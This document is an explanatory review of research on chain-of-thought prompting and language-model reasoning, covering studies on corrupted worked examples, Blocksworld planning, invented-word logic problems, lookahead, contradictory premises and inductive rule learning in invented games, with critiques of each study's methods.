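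The researchers rewrote all the examples this way. In separate tests, they scrambled the order of the reasoning steps or replaced them with steps about something else, such as a woman who wants to donate her hair.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Steps in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

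According to the paper's summary, examples with invalid steps preserve more than 80% to 90% of performance, depending on the measure. That includes the part of the score that the model gets without any steps. On GSM8K, invalid steps kept about 73% of the gain over the answers-only prompt. The pattern was similar on Bamboogle, a set of factual questions from work on self-ask prompting, in which a model generates its own follow-up questions.

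The model didn't imitate the bad logic. Its steps were nearly always valid when it reached a correct answer after invalid examples, and its mistakes were of the same types as after valid examples. It did pick up other features, though, and after the unrelated examples, 15 of the 20 chains the researchers read were about the wrong subject, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason about such problems in training, and that the examples mostly showed it what form the output should take. This fits Kojima and colleagues' experiment, where giving two worked examples instead of none made only a small difference. It also fits a result for Flan-PaLM, which was specifically trained on chains of thought for both kinds of task. None of the changes to the examples had a significant effect on that model.

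The researchers corrupted the examples, not the model's own steps, so the study doesn't show that logic is unimportant in a chain of thought. The invalid examples also kept much that could be useful. Most of their numbers came from the question, each sentence contained one small calculation, and each calculation used the previous result. They therefore still showed the model roughly how finely to divide a problem, even though the subtasks were wrong. Finally, the result concerns kinds of problem the model had met in training. Wang and colleagues say models may still be able to learn new reasoning from examples, and on SCAN, examples of splitting made a very large difference.

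### How general a lesson models take from block stacking

A fairer test of learning from examples would use problems that are easy to lengthen and vary. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses Blocksworld, a standard problem in automated planning research. The model gets a starting arrangement of blocks and a goal, and has to list the moves that lead from one to the other. It can move only one block at a time, and that block must have nothing on top of it.

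Most of their tests used an especially easy version, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal gives. The researchers wrote prompts that ranged from very general to very specific and tried them on 261 of these problems:

| Prompt | Meant for | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
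| The problem alone | any problem | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | any problem | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Examples that justify every move | any planning problem | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Examples that unstack everything, then rebuild | any Blocksworld problem | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Examples that build one stack from the table | these problems only | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

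The researchers also wrote an even narrower prompt, for problems where the goal always puts the blocks in alphabetical order. When they tested each prompt on the range of problems it was meant for, only those for the narrowest ranges brought meaningful improvement. Accuracy also fell steeply as stacks grew. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks and the tests went up to 20, but no prompt worked reliably beyond a handful of blocks. An ordinary planning program solved every problem.

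Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns in the examples instead of learning a procedure. Their results on problem length support this, because the procedure for 20 blocks is the same as for three. Their evidence on prompt generality is weaker than the paper suggests. They write that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the best result, but the unstack-and-rebuild examples took GPT-4 to 51.3%, not far below 59.3%. With Claude 3 Opus, the unstack-and-rebuild examples did better than the specific ones.

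Stechly and colleagues found the same decline with length in one of the two tasks that Wei and colleagues had used to argue the opposite. In the original experiments, the largest PaLM model saw examples with two-word names and then correctly joined the last letters of four words 63.0% of the time, which suggested some ability to generalize to longer problems. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo on up to 20 words, and accuracy fell to the level of a prompt without steps. Its answers for long lists tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. Accuracy declined much less on the other task, which involved a coin, and stayed above 90% until there were 31 people to track. On both tasks, wrong worked examples did nearly as well as correct ones, much as Wang and colleagues had found on GSM8K.

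In another test, the researchers gave models long arithmetic expressions with nested brackets, such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9. Only 118 different one-step calculations can occur in such expressions, so the researchers could test them all. GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got every one right. Yet GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on whole expressions fell as the expressions got longer, and averaged about 50% with worked examples.

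Stechly and colleagues take this to mean that errors weren't accumulating from step to step, and that the model had failed to learn the method. The test does rule out wrong sums as the explanation, but it is less decisive about other execution errors. To simplify a long expression, a model also has to find the innermost bracket and copy everything else correctly at each step. Copying errors would also accumulate with length, and the 118 short calculations don't test copying or finding the innermost bracket.

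*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that in Blocksworld, models given worked examples often copied their style but missed the solution. Models also lost track of where the blocks were as they carried out a plan. The paper adds that a chain of thought tends to follow a single sequence of steps, whereas planning can require trying several routes and going back.

### Reasoning models on larger block problems

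Reasoning models have since solved block problems far larger than those GPT-4 failed to solve. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), since updated with newer models, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on 45 new Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Some of these problems take more than 1,000 moves. The prompt contained the rules, a list of common pitfalls, and two solved examples from other kinds of planning problem, so no model could copy a block-stacking method from it.

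| Model or program | Solved, out of 45 | Solved with all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Best planning program | 29 | 29 |

Across eight types of planning problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 out of 360 problems and the best planning program solved 234. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem but often need only seconds on a single processor, so the language models needed much more computing power.

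Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved block problems by moving every block to the table and then building the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach GPT-4 this method through worked examples, but Gemini used it without any. The method is well known and presumably appears in Gemini's training data, so Gemini may not have invented it. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocksworld even when random strings had replaced all the names. But it did equally well on some types of problem that it never recognised under the random strings, so recall can't fully explain its planning.

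Unstacking everything always works, but it can take up to twice as many moves as necessary. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether Gemini 3 Pro can find short plans. In most of the problems, the model has to pull certain blocks out of separate towers and stack them. These problems divide into an independent subtask for each tower, followed by the stacking.

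In one of their smaller problems, which has 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on top of block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Removing each of these ten blocks takes two actions, lifting it and putting it down, so clearing blocks 3 and 16 takes 20. Picking up block 3 and placing it on block 16 takes two more, for a minimum of 22. The summary of Gemini's reasoning lists the same subtasks in the same order: clear block 3, clear block 16, pick up block 3, stack it. Nobody had asked Gemini for subtasks, although the prompt included one solved Blocksworld problem.

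Gemini solved some problems that required retrieving more than 100 blocks. Its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per action, which suggests that it worked through the moves one after another. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as abstract networks of nodes and links, with no mention of blocks or tables. Gemini could still solve many of these, but it began to fail at smaller sizes than it did with the block versions.

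Gemini found efficient plans less often when each tower contained two of the required blocks, which made the subtasks depend on one another. It solved about 58% of problems in both versions, but the share with the shortest possible plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Even the 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the model as following the optimum almost perfectly. Still, Gemini could find a suitable decomposition without help, at least on these problems.

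The model also failed on very large problems. When tests increased the height of the towers, the number of towers and the number of required blocks together, its plans went from optimal to invalid, and few were valid but not optimal. The failed attempts tended to have the longest chains of thought. Bohnet and colleagues suspect a limit on how much the model can work through in one response. Whether there is such a limit is also a question for the Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles.

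### What a step-by-step prompt adds now

Asking a reasoning model to think step by step helps very little. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School technical report. They asked each model every question 25 times with the instruction "Think step by step" and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly.

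The step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1 points for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20% to 80% longer. Models without built-in reasoning gained more, up to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The step-by-step instruction sometimes raised average accuracy but made answers less consistent. With it, the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 percentage points. Meincke and colleagues think the extra steps caused occasional mistakes on questions that would otherwise have been easy for the model.

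Part of the older models' gain also came from comparing chain-of-thought prompts with prompts that told the model to answer directly. That instruction stops a model from writing steps it would otherwise have written, and many of these models did write steps when the prompt didn't say how to answer. The reasoning models in the report date from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's later advice to leave the steps to the model is consistent with the report's results. In 2026, Bohnet and colleagues similarly gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules of Blocksworld, one solved problem and the new problem, with no instruction to reason.

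## Deductions with invented words

A model may do well on a familiar puzzle such as Blocksworld partly from memory. Logic problems about made-up things, like the ones Dutta and colleagues gave Llama-2, reduce this risk because the model has to rely on the rules in the prompt. Researchers usually generate these problems with a program that records every rule and every valid deduction. A second program can use that record to check each line of a chain of thought as well as the answer.

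### A wrong turn at a fork

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on problems of this kind. In one problem, Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. Every zumpus is a tumpus, every tumpus is a wumpus, every wumpus is an impus, and every impus is a dumpus. Dumpuses are not hot, so Alex isn't either. Dumpuses are also vumpuses, and vumpuses are numpuses, but these facts are irrelevant to the question.

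| | Correct proof | What text-davinci-002 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–4 | Alex is a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus | The same |
| Step 5 | Alex is not hot | Alex is a vumpus |
| Step 6 | | Alex is a numpus |
| Step 7 | | Alex is a jompus |
| Steps 8–10 | | Alex is a rompus, a zumpus and feisty |
| "Alex is hot" | False | True |

The model went wrong at step 5, where two rules about dumpuses applied and it picked the useless one. The problem has no rule about what numpuses are, so the model made one up at step 7, which led it back to zumpuses.

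Because the problems use a small, fixed grammar, Saparov and He's program could turn each sentence of an answer back into a logical statement and check whether it followed from the rules and the earlier sentences. A step counted as misleading if it started from the correct proof but reached a statement outside it. "Alex is a vumpus" is valid but misleading, so it is a decomposition error, while "Alex is a jompus" is invalid and so is an execution error.

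On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of the model's steps were valid and 5.9% were invalid. Yet when the rules appeared in the reverse of the order the proof needed, only about 55% of its proofs were correct. The first mistake in a wrong proof was most often a misleading step, a valid deduction that left the correct path. The model sometimes returned to that path, but this became less likely the longer it stayed off it. In smaller models, the first mistake was more often an invalid or skipped step, so choosing which deduction to make became the main difficulty only in models that could reliably make single deductions.

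Two attempted fixes made no significant difference. The first was to sample 40 chains of thought per problem and take the best-supported proof, which was correct 56% of the time. More samples would not have helped, because on problems it got wrong, the model tended to assign the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one. The second was to use worked examples that explored a dead end and then backed out of it, which gave 55% correct.

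The model did much better with true facts about real animals than with invented words, and going from three steps to five did not lower its accuracy. When the problems used real words in false statements, such as "All mammals are cats", it did slightly worse than with invented words. This supports using invented words, since a test with true facts would have overestimated how well the model could deduce.

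The choices in these problems are simple, though. Each category belongs to at most one broader category, so the model mostly had to decide whether to state a property or move on to the next category. In Alex's problem, it only had to notice which of the two rules mentioned being hot. Saparov, Pang and colleagues also point out in *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* that earlier tests had mostly used a single rule of deduction or proofs of a specific size, with worked examples drawn from the same kind of problem. It would now be more useful to find out whether newer models still choose the wrong step when the choice is harder.

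### Choices that require looking further ahead

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the choice harder in a controlled way. In one small example, Fae is "inesam", and the goal is to prove that Fae is "detmi". Anyone who is inesam is both "appddi" and "imuack". Being appddi leads only to being "moeodf", while being imuack leads to being detmi. The model has to give only the next step of the proof, which is that Fae is imuack.

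The two branches look equally good at first, and the right one becomes clear only after two rounds of following the rules. Rameshkumar and colleagues call the number of rounds needed the lookahead. A long proof with no forks has a lookahead of 1, because there is only one possible next step at each point.

The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3 did well at small lookaheads, but their accuracy began to collapse at a lookahead somewhere between 10 and 64. It then settled near chance, which is one half with two branches and one quarter with four. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, collapsed at smaller lookaheads. The reasoning models rarely reached their output limits, so running out of space did not cause their collapse.

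Poor planning seems to explain only part of these failures. In another version of the task, the model had to find a route through a long list of numbered links. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 chains of thought in which R1 had wrongly concluded there was no route. In 15, R1 had overlooked a link it needed partway along, and in five it had missed one of the branches at the start and then consistently followed the wrong one. Accuracy also fell on long routes with no forks, but was nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in the order of the route. So a large part of the difficulty was finding the right line in a long, shuffled list.

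Training can improve the choice of branch considerably. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to name the next proof step without a chain of thought. It reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256 when they raised the difficulty gradually, but stalled at about 45% when they included the full range of difficulty from the start. This isn't a fair comparison with o3, because the small model had trained on exactly this kind of problem. Progress slowed as training went on, and the fitted curves suggest that each model has a maximum lookahead, which was higher for larger models.

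A model can choose a correct next step even if it couldn't have finished the proof. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave credit only for complete, correct proofs. The study trained small Llama models on the records of A\*, a search method that always extends the most promising partial route, judged by the steps taken so far and an estimate of those remaining. On a standard set of logic problems, the best version of a 3-billion-parameter model went from almost no correct proofs to 93.5%, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, given examples in the prompt, reached 79.6%. DeepSeek's correct proofs contained few unnecessary steps, but that measure excludes its incorrect proofs, where bad choices would do the most harm.

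### Long chains and contradictory premises

If a problem has no forks, even small models can apparently follow very long chains. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested this on sixteen open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Seven were instruction-tuned models, which normally answer directly, and nine were reasoning models. The test has three phases, illustrated here with made-up labels and an arrow for "if … then":

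| Phase | Rules and facts | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | blen → trok → vash → plim. Blen is true. | Is plim true? | True |
| Irrelevant rules | blen → trok → vash → plim → dorn. Also, quib → zemp. Blen is true. | Is dorn true? | True |
| Contradiction | blen → trok → vash → plim → dorn → skag. Also, quib → zemp. Blen is true. Vash is false. | Is skag true? | Indeterminate |

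In the third problem, the first two rules imply that vash is true, but another premise is that it is false. The conflict is in the middle of the chain, so a model can't find it just by looking for the word "skag".

The first phase used chains of up to 128 rules, and the second added up to 128 irrelevant rules to a chain of four. The third tested contradictions placed before or after a chain of five. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

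| Type of model | Chain of 128 rules | Most irrelevant rules tested | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (7) | 100% | 80% to 100% | 0% to 0.3% |
| Reasoning (9) | 70% to 100% | 65% to 100% | 7.5% to 72.5% |

Each chain-length score is based on at most 20 problems, so small differences between models could be due to chance, but the drop on contradictions is far too large for that. Most of the small reasoning models did better when the contradiction came last, but two of the three larger ones did better when it came first.

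The main objection is that the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. That word more naturally suggests that the rules don't settle the question. "True" is also a defensible answer, because the chain leads to skag, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether a model detected the contradiction.

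The high scores are also less impressive than they look. The right answer was "True" in every problem of the first two phases, so a program that always printed "True" would score 100%, 100% and 0%, exactly as Gemma 3 27B did. The instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, which is too few to work through 128 rules one by one. They may have followed the chain internally, or recognized a familiar pattern and assumed the conclusion held. A fairer test would include chains that end in "False" and instructions for what to answer when premises conflict. In *QMFOL (2026)*, a logic test with the options "True", "False" and "Unknown", most models scored above 98% on the true statements but generally did worse on the false ones. GPT-5.4 at high effort wrongly marked 5.7% of the false statements "Unknown", so newer models do at least use a third option.

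Separate evidence suggests that models can detect a contradiction without reporting it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted (2025)* describes a word problem that gives two incompatible amounts of yarn. DeepSeek-R1 discussed the conflict in its chain of thought but not in its answer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same gap.

A model can also be trained to look for contradictions. *Sequent-Prover (2026)* describes a 4-billion-parameter model that uses a logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. In one problem, the model found that the premises were compatible with neither a statement nor its opposite. It then checked the premises alone and correctly concluded that they contradicted each other, but it didn't at first connect this finding to the answer "Uncertain". This is close to what the objection to Islam and colleagues' test would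 predict, since the model had found the conflict but did not know which label to give.

### Correct steps followed by the wrong answer

A model can also get every step right and still state the wrong conclusion. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) found this in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* with their Novel Operator Test. The test uses logical operators, which combine two true-or-false values into one. Some are familiar, such as AND and OR, and others have invented names. The prompt defines each operator with a table. For instance, DREM gives True only when its two inputs match.

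Take the chain ((A DREM B) DREM C) DREM D, where A and D are True, and B and C are False:

1. A and B differ, so the first result is False.
2. That False matches C, so the second result is True.
3. That True matches D, so the final result is True.

Depth here means the number of operations, which is 3 for this chain. The brackets fix the order, so the model doesn't have to choose its subtasks.

At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors in 450 problems. In all 31, it carried out the seven steps correctly, got True from the last one, and then gave False as its answer. These are joining errors of an especially odd kind, because the last step was already the answer. (Research on biased chains of thought looks at a different problem, in which plausible steps hide what really produced the answer.)

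Rao and colleagues then ran what they call a self-correction probe. They showed Claude each of the 31 chains in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude was right all 31 times, and GPT-4o was right 30 times. So the text contained the correct value, and Claude could read it. The probe doesn't explain why Claude had written the opposite.

The researchers suggest that Claude answers "False" by default when uncertainty builds up over a long chain. But it made only five errors at depth 8, which doesn't fit this explanation well. They guess that it became more cautious with longer chains, but didn't test this. When they reran the depth-7 problems, the overall rate of these errors stayed at about 6%, whether they set the output's randomness to zero or raised it. However, with randomness at zero, fewer than half of the original 31 problems failed in the same way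 again. Claude seems to have had a stable tendency to make this error, but the problems that triggered it varied partly by chance.

Rao and colleagues call these content failures, in which the model writes out its reasoning in full and still answers wrongly. In a strategy failure, the model answers too briefly to work the problem out. GPT-4o did this at depth 2 with TARN, an operator that gives True only when both inputs are False. It wrote about five tokens on average and scored 36%. On the longer depth-3 problems, it wrote about 321 tokens and scored 98%.

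A prompt that made the models look up each step in the table helped with both kinds of failure. It raised GPT-4o's score on TARN at depth 2 by 62 percentage points. On a new set of 300 problems at depth 7, it cut Claude's errors from 34 to zero.

The standard prompt may be part of the explanation. It told models to answer with only "True" or "False", so GPT-4o's answers were short partly because it was following the instruction. When the researchers asked it to show its steps, its score on TARN at depth 2 rose from 33% to 100%. Claude had written out its steps despite the instruction, and asking for them might have prevented its errors too. The researchers tried that request only on GPT-4o, at depths 2 and 5.

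The unfamiliar names alone did little harm. One invented operator, ZENT, had the same truth table as the standard XOR, and at depth 5 no model did significantly worse on it than on XOR. Llama 3.1 70B struggled with operators whose logic was less familiar. At depths 8 and 9, it scored above 90% on ZENT, but about 28 points lower on the four novel operators than on the standard ones.

### Three abilities that can come apart

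Choosing a useful step, noticing a conflict and stating the conclusion seem to be separate abilities, in that a model can do well at one and badly at another. Text-davinci-002 made valid deductions but took the wrong branch. Claude Sonnet 4 had no branch to choose and made no mistakes in its steps, but misreported the result. Among the reasoning models Islam and colleagues tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored lowest on chains of 128 rules (70%) but tied for highest on contradictions. The three studies used different models and prompts, though, so they can't show how closely these abilities are related within one model.

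The weakest ability has also changed over time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked 24 models released since late 2024 to write and check proofs in a very simple formal language. Their checking program ignores small notation slips and finds the first real error. The strongest models often had a good overall strategy for a proof but made mistakes carrying it out, roughly the reverse of what Saparov and He had found in 2022. Tasks that require keeping track of many possibilities at once were still among the hardest tasks, some of which no model could solve.

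Models in this study also wrote invalid steps that they rejected when asked about the same inference on its own. Checking each step separately could therefore catch some of these errors. Claude had similar success in the self-correction probe, but its original steps were not wrong, so this check would have caught its 31 wrong answers only if it also compared the last step with the stated conclusion.

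## Working out hidden rules in card, dice and chess games

In induction problems, the model has to work out a rule from examples, whereas in the deduction problems above, the rules were in the prompt. The model isn't told which features matter, so it has to decide what to examine, such as colours, distances or sums. If it picks the wrong feature, it can reason carefully at length without getting closer to the rule.

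In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning models are worse at working out hidden rules than models that answer directly. The paper is the final version of the 2025 preprint *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, with several added checks.

### Four games with invented rules

The researchers wrote transcripts of four games. Each game mixes normal rules, which are mostly familiar, with special rules that they made up.

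| Game | A normal rule | A special rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Move any number of squares diagonally | Move any distance in a straight line, then exactly two squares vertically |
| Texas Hold'em | A flush beats a straight | Five consecutive primes, such as 2-3-5-7-J, beat three of a kind |
| Dice | A triple beats a pair | A roll with a prime total beats even a triple |
| Blackjack | A hand of exactly 21 wins | A hand with a prime total wins, even above 21 |

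A chess transcript shows moves by eight types of piece, four with normal rules and four with special ones. Each type appears at least three times. The model must state the rules in words. GPT-4o then judges three times whether a stated rule matches the real one, and the majority verdict counts.

Four of the eight models were conventional (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) and four were reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini). Most scored above 90% on normal rules, though they may have recognised moves such as the bishop's from training. On special rules, the reasoning models did worse than the conventional ones in all four games. For the special chess rule in the table above, according to the paper's text, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65% and the reasoning models scored below 25%. The detailed results show a smaller gap between the two DeepSeek models,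 where V3 scored 48% and R1 scored 34%. Across all six special chess rules, GPT-4o averaged 41% and o3 17%, while V3 averaged 31% and R1 14%.

Three people checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 rules, and a majority of them agreed with every verdict. But all 100 rules came from o3, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o graded its own answers more leniently.

A small set of moves can also fit more than one rule. In one of the paper's examples, a piece goes from c3 to f4. The real rule is a straight line followed by one diagonal square, but the model answered a straight line followed by one vertical square. Both rules allow that move. Other moves in the transcript may have ruled out the model's answer, but there were only about three moves per piece, so some wrong answers were probably reasonable.

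### Whether reasoning caused the gap

The models in the main comparison differ in more than whether they reason. The versions of R1 and QwQ tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and Grok-3-Mini is also a small model. Size is less likely to explain why OpenAI's o1 and o3 both trailed GPT-4o by about 24 percentage points, but those models also had different training.

Jin and colleagues ran one test in which they told a single model, GPT-4o, to think step by step. Its accuracy changed by no more than 2 points on any special chess rule. But the prompt asked GPT-4o to extract the rule first and explain its reasoning afterwards. If GPT-4o followed that order, the steps came too late to affect the answer. Wei and colleagues had already found that steps written after the answer don't help.

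In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison by prompting the same models with and without chain of thought. They chose six tasks from psychology in which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Chain of thought consistently made the models do worse on three of them.

One of the three closely resembles the hidden-rule games. The model sees 15 strings of letters generated by a small artificial grammar and has to say whether a new string fits. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also fell in six of the seven other models tested this way, though often by only a few points. The paper's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares o1-preview with GPT-4o, so it has the same weakness as the comparison in the games.

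Another task shows more clearly how reasoning steps can do harm. The model must learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories. It gets feedback after every guess and goes through the list repeatedly until it gets all ten right. One feature predicts the category in 80% of cases. Each vehicle also has a unique licence plate, so the model can instead memorise which plate goes with which category.

| Model | Rounds needed, answering directly | Rounds needed with chain of thought |
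|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With chain of thought, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight correct out of ten, the score the imperfect rule would give. When Liu and colleagues firmly told the models to match licence plates, chain of thought did as well as answering directly. The harm therefore came largely from a decomposition error, in which the models looked for a general rule when they only needed to look up earlier answers.

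The third task was to recognise a face among others that fit the same description, so describing it in words is of little use. Results on the remaining three tasks were mixed. On one set of statement pairs, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9%. The researchers had picked tasks where they expected problems, so their results don't show how common the harm is. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at learning patterns from examples more broadly, with 16 models and nine datasets, and its results also contradicted the view that chain of thought generally helps.

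Some newer models still do worse with reasoning switched on. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when the prompt had one example. Gemma4-31B had nearly mastered four of the tasks, and reasoning made almost no difference on those. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker means but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes reached the right answer first and then abandoned it as it kept reasoning.

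### How a badly aimed question adds to the error

To explain the harm, Jin and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. Call the right answer y and the model's belief after step k m_k. At each step the model asks a sub-question and gets some evidence:

evidence = a_k × (y − m_(k−1)) + noise.

The term in brackets is what the model still has to learn. a_k measures how well the sub-question targets it, from 1 for a perfect question, through 0 for an irrelevant one, to −1 for one that points in exactly the wrong direction. The noise represents mistakes in answering the sub-question.

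The model then moves its belief by a fraction g of the evidence, so m_k = m_(k−1) + g × evidence. The error is e_k = m_k − y. Subtracting y from both sides gives

e_k = (1 − g·a_k) × e_(k−1) + g × noise.

(The paper puts a minus sign before the noise, which makes no difference because the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative.) A poor a_k corresponds to a decomposition error and the noise to execution errors. With g = 0.5 and no noise, the error after each step, as a share of the starting error, is:

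| Aim of the sub-questions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (a = 0.8) | 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% | 8% |
| Irrelevant (a = 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading (a = −0.4) | 120% | 144% | 173% | 207% | 249% |

Each step multiplies the model's error by 0.6 in the first case and by 1.2 in the last. Misleading questions therefore increase the error with each step, even if the model answers them all correctly.

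The paper also claims to prove that there is always a best number of steps, after which the error rises because noise builds up. This doesn't follow if a and g stay the same. Each step adds new noise, but a well-aimed step also shrinks the whole error, including the noise left over from earlier steps. The proof leaves out this shrinking, so its accumulated noise grows without limit. If a = 0.8, g = 0.5 and the noise is typically 20% of the starting error, for example, the typical error falls towards 12.5% of its starting value and never rises.

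There is a best length if later questions are worse than earlier ones. Three steps with a = 0.8 reduce the error to 22%, but two more with a = −0.4 raise it to 31%, so the model should have stopped after three. This could easily happen in practice, since a model that has tried the obvious features may move on to stranger ones. Large late steps based on noisy evidence could have a similar effect.

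Real models show both patterns. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lists several studies in which too much reasoning lowered accuracy, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes gains from extra reasoning time that typically level off.

### What went wrong in the failed chains

Jin and colleagues sorted the failures of R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini into decomposition errors, three types of error in solving subtasks, and errors in stopping or summing up. Each range below covers the three models.

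| Game | Decomposition | Invented rule | Overgeneralisation | "Math overuse" | Stopping or summing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4–6% | 14–17% | 22–26% | 47–52% | 1–7% |
| Texas Hold'em | 9–14% | 15–26% | 12–22% | 40–59% | 4–8% |
| Dice | 3–10% | 11–19% | 10–23% | 49–61% | 2–7% |
| Blackjack | 7–9% | 18–22% | 13–29% | 40–53% | 3–7% |

The three types of solving error make up 79% to 95% of failures, so the paper concludes that models mostly choose suitable subtasks and then solve them badly. That conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers classified "math overuse" (applying arithmetic where it doesn't belong).

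In their example, the piece actually moves in a straight line and then two squares vertically. The model correctly calculates the straight-line distance from b1 to i3 as about 7.28, but then concludes that the piece can go anywhere within a distance of about 8. Because distance is irrelevant to the real rule, this is a decomposition error by the definition used here.

The paper's own example of a decomposition error is very similar. For the same chess rule, the model checks whether a square's row and column numbers are prime, then concludes that they must add up to a prime. This arithmetic also has nothing to do with the rule, but the paper puts it in the other category.

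If "math overuse" counts as a decomposition error, the ranking of causes reverses. Decomposition errors then account for 49% to 68% of failures. They outnumber the other solving errors in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and model and tie with them in the last. Some cases of "math overuse" may still be true solving errors, so the real share could lie between the two counts.

The label is also strange for the dice games, where it is most common. All four special dice rules are about numbers: prime totals, prime dice, odd and even dice, and a third die that differs from a pair by one. A model that tried arithmetic there was using the right kind of reasoning, even if it tried the wrong calculation.

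Two annotators labelled 100 failures separately and agreed on 90 of them, so they applied the categories consistently, but the categories could still divide the errors in the wrong place. The last category also mixes different kinds of error. In the theory it means stopping too early or too late, but in the paper's example a model describes a diagonal shift in its reasoning and writes "vertical" in its answer, which is closer to a joining error.

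### Three remedies and their gains

The researchers tried one remedy for each kind of error. The first gave the model a fixed list of subtasks: identify the elements, propose a rule, and check it. The second showed it a sample of careful reasoning that avoided arithmetic. The third limited its output to 1,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on the six special chess rules.

| Remedy | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-Mini | QwQ-32B |
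|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 13.7% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Fixed subtasks | 22.3% | 18.1% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| Sample reasoning | 45.1% | 36.3% | 31.1% | 22.9% |
| Token limit | 30.1% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 14.0% |
| All three | 50.0% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 21.6% |

The sample reasoning helped most by far, although according to the paper's text, the fixed subtasks worked best in chess. For Grok-3-Mini and QwQ, the sample reasoning alone worked slightly better than all three remedies together.

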